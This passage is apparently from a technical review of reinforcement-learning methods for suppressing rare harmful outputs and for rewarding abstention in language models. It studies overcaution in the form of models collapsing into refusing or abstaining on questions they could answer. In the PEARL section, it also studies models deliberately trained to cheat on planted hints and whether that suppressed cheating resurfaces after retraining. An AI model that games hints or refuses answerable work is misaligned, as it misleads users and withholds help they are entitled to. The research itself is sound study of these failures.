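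Earlier methods handled this trade-off differently. Unlikelihood training, from 2019, minimises −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token. As Zhao and colleagues point out, this multiplies the direct push on log p by p/(1 − p). The multiplier is 1 at a token probability of 50% and about 0.001 at 0.1%, so penalising rare tokens does little harm but barely suppresses them. Gradient-ascent unlearning, which developers use to make a model forget particular data, applies the direct push at full strength. Since log p has no lower limit, the push never stops by itself, and developers usually add a second loss on data the model should retain. Negative preference optimisation, from 2024, weights the push by how far the output's probability has fallen relative to the starting model. Even an output that was rare at the start therefore gets the full push at first, and the push fades as training suppresses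 it.

RePULSe applies the direct push to rare outputs at every step. Squeezing should be worst for these outputs, so the ordinary loss and the anchor have to limit the damage. Zhao and colleagues tried values of α from 0.003 to 1 and usually got the best results between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values reduced the average return too much.

### When negative updates outweigh positive ones

Evidence that negative updates can harm a whole run comes mainly from training on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examines training on stale samples, which come from an earlier version of the policy and which developers reuse to save computation. Training on fresh samples remained stable, but as the samples became staler, the policy's entropy (a measure of how widely it spreads its probability) fell faster, gradients exploded and some runs collapsed.

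In these runs, above-average answers accounted for a minority of the tokens and a minority of the contribution to the loss. Xi and colleagues say this happened because the model failed often early in training and because it wrote longer answers to hard questions, so failed answers contained more tokens.

Xi and colleagues also tested the effect of pushing down unlikely tokens. GRPO and PPO ignore a token once its probability has moved too far in the intended direction since sampling, typically above 1.2 times or below 0.8 times its original value. When they raised the upper limit, training included more unlikely tokens from good answers, performance improved and entropy stopped falling. When they relaxed the lower limit, training included more unlikely tokens from bad answers, performance dropped and entropy collapsed sooner. Both results are what one would expect from the squeezing effect.

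Their method, BAPO, adjusts both limits during training, aiming for above-average tokens to supply at least 40% of the loss. On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, their 32-billion-parameter model scored 87.1% and 80.0%, compared with 84.6% and 78.8% with GRPO. The gain is less than one of the 30 problems in each edition, so the stability results are stronger evidence for the method.

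Sana and colleagues, whose sweep of weights for negative samples favoured a value of 0.6, derive how often negative samples outnumber positive ones. If each of N answers is correct with probability p, the expected ratio is

(1 − p)/p × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)] / [1 − p^(N−1)]

With eight answers per question, this gives 4.7 negative samples for each positive one when p is 10%, and the ratio approaches seven as p approaches zero. This count overstates the imbalance because advantages within a group sum to zero. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its positive advantage is seven times the size of each failure's negative one, so the positive and negative totals are equal in size. Failures outweigh successes only if something else differs, such as their length.

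The adaptive version of HPO sets the weight of negative samples to the ratio of positive to negative samples in each batch, kept between 0.4 and 1. It reached a reward of 0.84 on the network-fault task, compared with 0.73 for GRPO. On a harder arithmetic puzzle, the reweighting only sped up early learning. A small Llama model scored 0.54 after 200 steps, compared with 0.40 for GRPO, but both methods scored 0.58 after 1,000 steps.

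These studies concern rare successes, whereas penalizing a rare harmful output produces rare failures, so negative samples would usually be the minority. The test of the lower limit is most likely to carry over, because it concerns unlikely tokens rather than the number of failures. A harmful output that appears once in a group receives a large negative advantage, and if its tokens were already unlikely, the update should squeeze the distribution in the same way.

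### Removed or hidden

A model that rarely produces bad outputs after training may produce them more often if someone trains it further. Zhao and colleagues didn't test RePULSe against further training, only against adversarial prompts, where it appeared to help in a set of ten attacks. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of further training, but on behaviours that were common before suppression.

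They first trained models to misbehave. One set learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed a wrong option. Among the questions that a model answers correctly without the hint, the exploit rate is the share on which it switches to the planted answer when the hint is present. They then tried to suppress the cheating using 1,000 other questions with hints. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on correct reasoning and answers, GRPO gave +1 for the right answer and −1 for the planted one, and gradient ascent made the cheating examples less likely while preserving normal answers to questions without hints.

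Their own method, PEARL, is a variant of GRPO. It stores cheating answers from the misbehaving model, cuts them off at random points, and has the policy continue from these partial answers as well as from the bare question. The reward and the gradient apply only to the continuation. This trains the policy to recover from partial bad answers that it would seldom begin itself. The entries below are percentages, averaged over three runs for the suppression methods.

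| | GPT-OSS-20B: exploit rate | Accuracy with hint | Qwen3-4B: exploit rate | Accuracy with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1 | 43.0 | 19.8 | 42.9 |
| Trained to cheat | 70.3 | 14.0 | 71.9 | 9.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 51.1 | 3.9 | 45.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7 | 31.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 50.8 | 74.8 | 1.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 55.4 | 1.6 | 48.1 |

Gradient ascent gave Qwen3-4B the lowest exploit rate in the table, but the model then answered fewer than 1% of hinted questions correctly. It had stopped giving the planted answer without learning to give the right one. Gradient ascent also broke the overall coherence of responses, according to He and colleagues. A developer who measured only the exploit rate would therefore have chosen the worst of these models.

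GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B in a different way. He and colleagues attribute this to too few samples resisting the hint, which left little contrast within groups to learn from. Starting with a short round of supervised training reduced the exploit rate to 1.3%, but accuracy without hints ended at 40.8%, compared with 49.7% for PEARL. Lack of contrast can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-OSS-20B began with only slightly more correct answers and trained without trouble.

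To test whether the suppression lasted, He and colleagues retrained the suppressed models on cheating examples. After 2,000 examples, GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate was 35.5% following supervised suppression, 36.3% following GRPO and 21.8% following PEARL. On Qwen3-4B, supervised suppression lasted better than PEARL at that scale. They also trained the suppressed models on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints. GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate still roughly doubled, to 11.1% after supervised suppression, 12.4% after GRPO and 4.1% after PEARL.

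An ordinary model can also learn to cheat, so the return of cheating doesn't by itself show that suppression had only hidden it. The original GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate rose from 26.1% to 70.3% after training on 2,000 examples, a fifth of them without hints. After supervised suppression, the same number of cheating examples raised the rate only from 5.9% to 35.5%. If suppression had only hidden the cheating, it would probably have come back faster than the original model learned it. The comparison is rough, since the two rounds of training may have differed in other ways. The rise after unrelated training could be either the trained cheating resurfacing or the model drifting back towards its original tendency to follow hints.

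Suppression lasted longer for a broader behaviour. He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, after which it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 29.5% of the time. Because there was no specific trigger to target, they used 500 general safety examples to suppress the behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate to 3.8%. After a supervised warm-up, GRPO reduced it to 3.2% and PEARL to 1.0%. After training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rates were 14.8% for supervised fine-tuning, 6.3% for GRPO and under 2% for PEARL.

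The half-finished answers seem to account for much of PEARL's advantage. When both methods used 24 samples per question, PEARL still ended with a lower rate of harmful answers than GRPO, especially after more retraining. Right after suppression, the two methods can look almost identical. Without the supervised warm-up, GRPO's rate was 0.25% and PEARL's was 0.13%.

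## Language models penalised for wrong answers

Wrong answers are far more common than the harmful outputs discussed so far, so a penalty on them applies often from the start of training. But a model can avoid every wrong answer by saying "I don't know" to every question. Abstention here means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, as opposed to refusing a request because it is dangerous.

### Scoring guesses and abstentions

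In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models state falsehoods confidently partly because developers grade them as in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed use this kind of grading.

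A companion post, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but it would score lower than the newer model if each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost even a twentieth of a point.

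The usual remedy is to score a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If q is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, which is above zero when q exceeds λ / (1 + λ), the threshold given earlier.

| Penalty λ | Answer only above this confidence | Average score for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
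| 4 | 80% | −1.0 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A developer can get the same thresholds by rewarding abstention instead. If a wrong answer scores 0, an abstention reward of 0.8 gives the same threshold as a penalty of 4. If a wrong answer scores −1 and abstaining scores r, the threshold is (1 + r)/2.

Telling a model the scoring rule is not enough to make it follow the threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put the rule in the prompt and tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA. The models abstained more when the penalty for errors was higher. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining.

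Training on the three-way score can work well. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with λ = 1. On CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, training cut wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. A right-or-wrong reward produced slightly more right answers (60.3%) but twice as many wrong ones (39.5%). Without documents, the same model's wrong answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, fell from 49.2% to 30.9%, while its right answers stayed at about 44%.

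The results were weaker where the model knew little. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, the model got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong without documents. That is a big improvement on the untrained model, which got 64.7% wrong, but it is still a lower score than a model would get by abstaining on every question.

### How sharply training reacts

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. They gave +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and varied the reward for abstaining.

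| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: right | Granite: abstained | Qwen-3-4B: right | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Granite's jump from 7% to 78% is far larger than that.

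The models' starting accuracy probably explains much of the pattern. Before training, and without the fifth option, Granite got 46.8% of questions right and Qwen got 67.5%. A model that couldn't tell easy questions from hard ones should answer every question if its average accuracy is above the threshold, and none if it is below. Granite's accuracy falls between the 37.5% and 50% thresholds, where its behaviour flipped. Qwen's accuracy was slightly above the highest threshold tested. Jha and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to abstention rewards, but this sweep can't separate the effects of size and starting accuracy.

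Granite could partly distinguish the questions it was likely to get right from the rest. At a reward of 0, it was right on about 71% of the few questions it attempted. Answering those questions would still have earned more than abstaining at a reward of 0.3, where the threshold is 65%, yet the model trained at that reward answered no questions. The 71% is based on about 20 answers, so this is only suggestive evidence of over-suppression.

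On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite had the opposite problem and did not learn to abstain. Before training, it abstained on only 0.03% of problems, even though the prompt offered the option. With eight samples per problem, only about one group of samples in 400 would contain an abstention to reinforce. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it solved 66% of problems and abstained on none.

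Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by first teaching the model to abstain, through supervised training. One version used "I don't know" as the correct response to every question the model had previously got wrong. Before this training, the model solved about half of the mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, it solved 21.3% and abstained on 44.4%. With a reward of 0, it solved 1.9% and abstained on 96.1%.

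The same treatment had almost no effect on MedMCQA. The model abstained on between 4% and 8% of questions at every reward from −0.5 to 0.1. At a reward of 0, the model without supervised training had abstained on 78%. So the reward alone doesn't determine how often a model abstains, and a developer can't carry a good setting over from one starting model or task to another.

A second version assigned "I don't know" to a random 30% of the supervised examples. On MedMCQA, raising the reward for abstaining from −0.25 to 0 increased abstention from 21% to 73%. The model was right on just under half of the questions it attempted in both cases, so the extra abstentions removed right and wrong answers about equally.

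### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had less success than Wei and colleagues with the same three-way reward. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions without documents, abstention rose quickly and accuracy fell. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. They call this the abstention trap and trace it to the mix of samples early in training.

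Suppose the model tries a question eight times, answering wrongly seven times and abstaining once. The abstention gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single right answer among seven failures would get. The size of the gap between the rewards for abstaining and for a wrong answer cancels out, so lowering the abstention reward from 0 to −0.9 would not weaken the push towards abstaining.

Training can still push a model towards abstaining when the group contains a right answer. With one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the advantages are +2.12 for the right answer, +0.71 for each abstention and −0.71 for each error. Under the +1/0/−1 reward, training makes abstention more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones, and less likely when right ones outnumber wrong ones. The overall effect therefore depends on which groups are most common. In early samples from two models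 on two datasets, Gao and colleagues found that, among the groups that can change the abstention rate, those with only errors and abstentions were the most common.

Some of this abstention is optimal, because at λ = 1 the model maximises its expected reward by abstaining whenever it is less than 50% confident, and Llama initially got only 38.7% of these questions right. But the model could have learned to answer more of them correctly, since training with a right-or-wrong reward raised its accuracy to 56.3%. A model that abstains early in training produces few right answers to learn from, and once all its samples are abstentions, it stops learning. A KL anchor does not reliably prevent this, as the next section explains.

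A search agent gives a clearer example of a model that learned to refuse even though answering would have earned more reward. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When refusing also earned 0, the agent got 49.3% right and refused 1.7% of the time. When refusing earned 0.05, it refused 99.9% of the time and got nothing right. Its average reward was about a tenth of what it could have earned by answering.

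The cancellation in GRPO is a likely cause, because it makes a refusal reward of 0.05 as strong as a reward of 1 in groups that contain only errors and refusals. Zhang and colleagues suggest another cause, that refusing is much easier than searching in several steps.

### Rewarding abstention only when the model cannot answer

KARL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, changes the reward according to whether any sample in the group is right:

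- If at least one is right, right answers earn +1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1.
- If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1.

The group thus gives a running estimate of which questions the model can answer as training proceeds. The threshold for answering is also lower than under the fixed reward. If seven other samples all attempt the question, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when the model's chance of being right is below about 20%. With fifteen others, the figure is about 13%. The threshold rises if other samples abstain, because they then can't give the right answer that would reduce the reward for abstaining. If all the samples abstain, each earns +1, so total abstention remains a stable outcome.

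Gao and colleagues guard against this by training in two stages. In the first stage, half of the questions use the new reward and half use a right-or-wrong reward, which gives 0 to both errors and abstentions. Under the right-or-wrong reward, groups without a right answer produce no update, so they can't push the model towards abstaining. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

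Here are the results on Natural Questions, in percent:

| | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Abstained | Wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

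KARL is the only method here that reduced wrong answers without also reducing right ones, apart from the right-or-wrong reward on Llama, which left far more errors. Whether KARL beats the fixed three-way reward depends on how much a wrong answer lowers the score. From these figures, KARL scores higher on Llama if a wrong answer subtracts less than 1.5 times what a right answer adds, and on Qwen only if it subtracts less than about 0.75 times as much. Above those levels, the more cautious models score higher.

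Both parts of the first stage seem necessary. When Gao and colleagues used only the new reward throughout, Llama abstained on 50.0% of questions and got 36.0% right. When they used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce and the final abstention rate was zero.

The fixed reward also affected tasks outside the training. After training on Natural Questions, Llama's abstention rate on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, rose from 2.1% to 28.1%, and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. With KARL it abstained on 11.3% and got 62.5% right. On biomedical questions, the fixed reward cut accuracy from 55.8% to 39.0%, while KARL raised it slightly, to 57.7%.

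Wei and colleagues avoided this damage with the same fixed three-way reward, so that reward can succeed, though not reliably. Their Llama model abstained on about 25% of Natural Questions, compared with 54% for Gao and colleagues' version. It is unclear why the results differed. The untrained model also scored differently in the two studies (43.9% and 38.7%), so their set-ups were not identical. Batch size strongly affected the speed of the collapse, so training details may matter as much as the reward.

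### Penalising the refusal rate

Zhang and colleagues' remedy for their search agent, AWA-RL, sets a separate refusal reward for each question and adjusts it when the agent refuses too often or too seldom. They first measure how often an agent trained without abstention answers each question correctly. If that share is p (treated as at least 5%), the starting reward for refusing is

1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the agent should refuse when its chance of success is below 50%. With γ = 0.2, that threshold is about 25%.

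The average of these starting rewards is the refusal rate that the trainer expects for a batch. If the agent refuses more often than that, the trainer lowers the reward for refusing, down to −1 when the agent refuses every question, and if it refuses less often, the trainer raises the reward, up to +1 when the agent never refuses. For example, if a question has a starting reward of 0.4 and the expected rate is 30%, the reward falls to zero when the agent refuses half of the batch and to −0.3 when it refuses 65%.

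Once the reward for refusing turns negative, it is lower than the 0 given for a wrong answer, so training discourages refusals in groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals. The drawback is that training then favours wrong answers over refusals. This change has to come before the agent refuses everything, because learning stops at that point.

AWA-RL prevented the collapse. With γ = 0.2, an agent trained without worked examples refused 24.6% of questions and got 45.9% right. When it answered, it was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the agent trained with a refusal reward of 0.

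Supervised training also prevented much of the collapse by itself. When the agent first learned from 5,000 worked examples by a stronger model, it refused 23.9% of questions under a fixed refusal reward of 0.2, instead of 92.1%. AWA-RL helped less from this starting point. With γ = 0.25, the agent refused a similar share of questions (22.5%) and got 50.9% of all questions right, compared with 48.8% under the fixed reward. When it answered, it was right 66.4% of the time, compared with 64.9%.

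These results come from one model and one kind of task. Zhang and colleagues also warn that tying refusals to past success could lead an agent to refuse more questions about minority cultures or in less widely used languages, where models tend to do worse.

### Stating the required confidence in the prompt

A fixed penalty gives a model one confidence threshold, but a medical service and a trivia game need different ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the threshold in the question itself, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because a mistake loses 3 points. For a threshold t, the matching penalty is t/(1 − t).

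An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, used GRPO to train a model on randomly chosen targets, but the model's rate of wrong answers barely changed with the target. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) attribute this to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Most groups contained only one or two kinds of outcome, and in those groups the division gave a penalty of 9 the same effect as a penalty of 1, so training did little to make the model respond to the target.

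Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. High targets then carry very large penalties (9 points at 90%, 99 points at 99%) and can dominate training, so RLEC multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)^b. Multiplying them by the same positive number doesn't change when answering is the better choice, but it limits the influence of high targets. The exponent b rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model gets a strong signal about the targets early on and more stable updates later. At b = 1 and a target of 90%, the reward is 0.1 for a right answer and −0.9 for a wrong one.

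He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with targets from 0 to 90%. When they raised the target in the prompt from 10% to 90%, the model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When they restored the division, the abstention rates for different targets became almost identical again. This is the most direct evidence so far that the division can cancel the effect of a developer's choice of penalty.

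On competition mathematics, the extra abstentions mostly replaced wrong answers. As the target rose from low levels, wrong answers fell quickly while the share of right answers hardly changed. But the model was still overconfident, with an average accuracy of 81% at a target of 90%. Its accuracy was furthest below the target on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions of which it could answer fewer than 5% correctly. Across all targets, it scored worse there than a model that always abstained.

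Another approach keeps the error penalty out of training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train a model to report its confidence, so that a separate rule can discard answers whose confidence is below any chosen target. In He and colleagues' comparison, this approach scored higher on average with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.173 against 0.153), while RLEC scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter one (0.188 against 0.146).

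In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) instead train a small classifier on the model's internal activations to estimate, as the model writes, the probability that its final answer will be right. Generation stops when this probability falls below a threshold, which a developer can change without retraining the model. This follows Elkan's advice to estimate probabilities first and apply the penalties for errors afterwards. On olympiad problems, the small model Phi-3 normally got 16% right. When the threshold was set so that it abstained on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the baseline methods.

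## Why the KL anchor does not prevent total abstention, and a proposed repair

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under some conditions, a KL anchor doesn't stop a model from drifting into total abstention. As the model stops answering, the anchor's pull and the reward signal both fade, and soon neither is strong enough to bring the answers back within a normal training run.

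### One factor in both gradients

Suppose the model first chooses whether to answer, a choice Che and colleagues call a gate. It answers with probability σ(v), where v is a score adjusted by training and σ is the same function as in the two-context model. Let m = q − λ(1 − q) be the average reward for answering under the three-way reward. The expected reward is σ(v) × m, so its gradient with respect to v is σ′(v) × m. The factor σ′(v) is largest when the model answers half of the time, and it approaches zero as the gate closes and the model stops answering.

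For the anchor, let π be the current probability of answering and π₀ the starting model's probability, with v₀ as the starting score. The KL divergence between the two choices is

π log(π/π₀) + (1 − π) log((1 − π)/(1 − π₀))

Its slope with respect to π is log(π/(1 − π)) − log(π₀/(1 − π₀)), which is just v − v₀. The slope of π with respect to v is σ′(v), so by the chain rule the anchor's gradient is σ′(v)(v − v₀). Putting the reward and the anchor together, the push on v is

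σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The term in brackets sets the direction of the push. The factor outside it scales the reward and the anchor equally.

For example, let λ be 4 and q be 60%, so m is −1. The starting model answers 88% of the time (v₀ = 2), and β is 0.01.

| Chance of answering | v | Push from the reward | Push from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2 | −0.105 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.250 | +0.005 |
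| 0.7% | −5 | −0.0066 | +0.0005 |
| 0.005% | −10 | −0.000045 | +0.000005 |

The anchor offsets more of the reward's push as the gate closes, but this share grows very slowly. In the last row it is only 12%, and the net push is about 6,000 times weaker than at 50%. The anchor and the reward would balance at v = −98, where the chance of answering is about 3 × 10^−43.

The anchor's total penalty is also small. Total abstention produces a divergence of about 2.1, which subtracts 0.02 points at β = 0.01, whereas answering at the starting rate loses 0.88 points. In this example, β would have to exceed about 0.41 for total abstention to score worse than the starting model. For models calibrated to public benchmark results, Che and colleagues put this threshold between 0.04 and 0.14, depending on how often the starting model answers. They give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β.

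When the anchor covers the whole output and not only the gate, it can even favour abstaining. Training changes the content of the model's answers, and the anchor penalises those changes only when the model answers, so a model can avoid that penalty by abstaining.

An entropy bonus has the same vanishing factor. The reverse KL divergence averages over the starting model's outputs instead of the current policy's, and it doesn't have this factor. Its pull approaches β × π₀ as the gate closes. In the example, it would hold the answer rate at about 0.9%, which is still far too low to be useful but would keep some answers in the training samples.

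### Three conditions for collapse

Abstaining is the right choice in this example, because 60% is below the 80% threshold that λ = 4 implies. Collapse becomes a problem when it also silences questions that the model would get right. In the class of policies that Che and colleagues analyse, this requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- All questions share a bounded readout. Each question's score is v = c₀ + c₁φ, where φ is a confidence signal between 0 and 1, and c₀ and c₁ are the same for every question.
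- Abstention is a discrete action that the model can choose during training.

Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard, with a 25% chance of a right answer, and 20% are easy, with a 95% chance. At λ = 4, answering a hard question loses 2.75 points on average and answering an easy one gains 0.75. If the gate is equally open for both, the hard questions push c₀ down about 15 times as strongly as the easy ones push it up. Since c₀ applies to every question, the gate closes on the easy ones too. In the two-context model, the biases spread the common context's preferred action to the other context in the same way.

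If answering everything gains points on average, the net push on c₀ is initially upward and the gate stays open. In a simulation with an average accuracy of 55%, a penalty of 4.5 caused a collapse and a penalty of 1 did not. On hard factual questions, though, answering everything can easily lose points on average. On AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that scores answers +1, −1 or 0, only three of the more than 36 leading models included at its 2025 launch scored above zero.

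If each question instead had its own gate, the hard questions could not affect the easy ones. Each score would settle at v₀ + m/β. For β = 0.01, that is 75 above the starting score for an easy question and 275 below it for a hard one, so both decisions would be correct.

The bound on φ limits how far an easy question's score can rise above a hard one's. The gap can't exceed the size of c₁, which grows only with the logarithm of training time. With an unbounded signal, some questions always have a signal strong enough to overcome a low c₀. In the simulations, a policy with an unbounded signal recovered fully by about 10,000 units of training time. After 10 million units, a policy with a bounded and weak signal still favoured abstaining on every question.

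Removing the abstain action also prevents the collapse, because the model then has to answer every question, and every sample shows whether an answer was right.

### Why the reward curve looks healthy

When the gate is nearly closed, σ′(v) almost equals the chance of answering, P. The score v therefore falls at a rate of |m| × P, and 1/P grows by |m| per unit of training time, so the average loss per question, |m| × P, is about 1/t after t units. In the single-gate example, the average reward would be about −0.01 after 100 units and −0.001 after 1,000.

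A developer watching this curve would see the reward rise steadily towards zero, the score for abstaining from everything. The developer can't tell from the reward alone whether the model is learning to avoid its mistakes or to abstain from everything, so they also need to track coverage, preferably on questions the model is known to answer well.

The collapse is temporary. The policy slowly learns to separate easy questions from hard ones, and eventually most of the few questions it still answers are easy. In Che and colleagues' main simulation, the average reward became positive after about 11,500 units, but abstaining remained the policy's most likely choice on every question until at least 30,000 units.

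### An effective penalty of 1

These results assume ordinary policy gradients. GRPO also changes the threshold that the model learns. Because the penalty cancels for a lone answer in a group of abstentions, only whether the answer is right affects its advantage. When answers are so rare that a group hardly ever contains two, the expected push on the gate is therefore proportional to

P × √(G − 1) × (2q − 1)

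This is positive whenever q is above one half. It no longer depends on the developer's λ, and the model trains as though the penalty were 1.

For example, a penalty of 4.5 means the model should answer only when it is more than 82% likely to be right. Answering a question it has a 70% chance of getting right loses 0.65 points on average, but once answers are rare, GRPO pushes the model towards answering it. If the chance is below 50%, GRPO still pushes the model towards abstaining.

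The effect depends on how often the model answers. When several answers usually appear in each group, the push changes sign at the intended threshold. For questions between 50% and 82%, training raises the answer rate when it is very low and lowers it when it is high. With a separate gate for each question, the answer rate on these questions would settle at around 1/G, so it would depend on the number of samples per question rather than on the penalty.

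Some GRPO variants discard groups whose rewards are all equal and sample again. Che and colleagues show that this doesn't help, because the expected push per generated sample stays the same. Resampling also weakens the anchor, because the anchor applies once per update and each update now uses many more samples. With groups of eight and an answer rate of 0.1%, the anchor's pull per sample falls by a factor of about 125.

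To check these predictions, Che and colleagues trained only a four-parameter gate on top of a frozen language model. At low answer rates, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 produced the same push. When the group size rose from 64 to 256, the answer rate at which the penalty began to matter fell by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

Full training runs also show that adjusting the rewards can give little control over how often a model abstains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, used GRPO with +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and varied the reward for abstaining. When abstaining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly every question. At −0.9, the share of questions it answered dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further to 0 made little difference. The cancellation in groups with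 only two kinds of outcome would produce this pattern.

These models still answered some questions, with coverage ranging from about 19% to 92% across three models and three sets of factual questions. Their penalty for errors was 1, as in TruthRL, so replacing it with an effective penalty of 1 would change nothing. Che and colleagues add that TruthRL's training data may have made answering earn more reward on average than abstaining.

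### Collapse in a language model

Che and colleagues tested for collapse by training all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. The model got 15% to 35% of its samples right on four fifths of the questions and at least 90% right on the rest. The penalty was 4.5. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering. They did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, which rules out that division as the cause.

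On 500 held-out questions from the easy group, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates, in all three runs. By update 8,000 it was below 0.00002. The model could still answer these questions. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training.

A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept their KL term and the same random numbers. The median stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions' penalties had caused the collapse on the easy ones. At the end of training, the collapsed models' reward gradient was zero on a fixed set of questions, and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10^−10. The control's reward gradient had a norm of 108.

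A single run with the 7B version began differently because this model, when allowed to abstain, answered only about half of the questions it could answer. It also collapsed within ten updates, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 more. Between updates 6,310 and 7,943 the median returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still abstaining on many questions. Most developers would have stopped the run or changed the reward long before then.

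Che and colleagues built the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, so their experiment gives little evidence of how often ordinary training collapses. Another team, He et al., trained one model to follow confidence targets in its prompt. They kept abstention as an action and avoided collapse, which their choice of targets may explain. If accuracy doesn't vary with the target, a model that answers every question gains points on average when its accuracy is above about 58% under their early rewards, or about 41% by the end of their reward schedule.

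### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

As a repair, Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and gives a confidence c between 0 and 1. During deployment, a separate rule withholds any answer whose confidence is below λ/(1 + λ), so the developer can change λ without retraining.

The confidence is scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between c and the outcome Y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The full reward is

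α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where α is the weight on being right. The slope of the expected reward with respect to c is 2(q − c). It pushes the confidence towards the true chance of being right, and it doesn't fade when the confidence reaches 0 or 1. An anchor does little harm here. If the starting confidence is 95%, the true chance is 25% and a quadratic anchor has a coefficient of 0.01, the trained confidence settles less than half a percentage point too high.

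This only works if the score keeps changing across the whole range. When Che and colleagues simulated a version with a constant score below the threshold, the learned confidence got stuck at 0.7499, almost exactly the threshold of 0.750.

The correctness term is necessary because the Brier score alone rewards predictable failure. With an honest confidence of c = q, the expected reward is

αq + 1 − q(1 − q)

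Its slope with respect to q is α − 1 + 2q. If α is zero, the slope is negative whenever q is below one half, so on hard questions the model gains by becoming less accurate and reporting lower confidence. Here are the expected rewards for an honest report:

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
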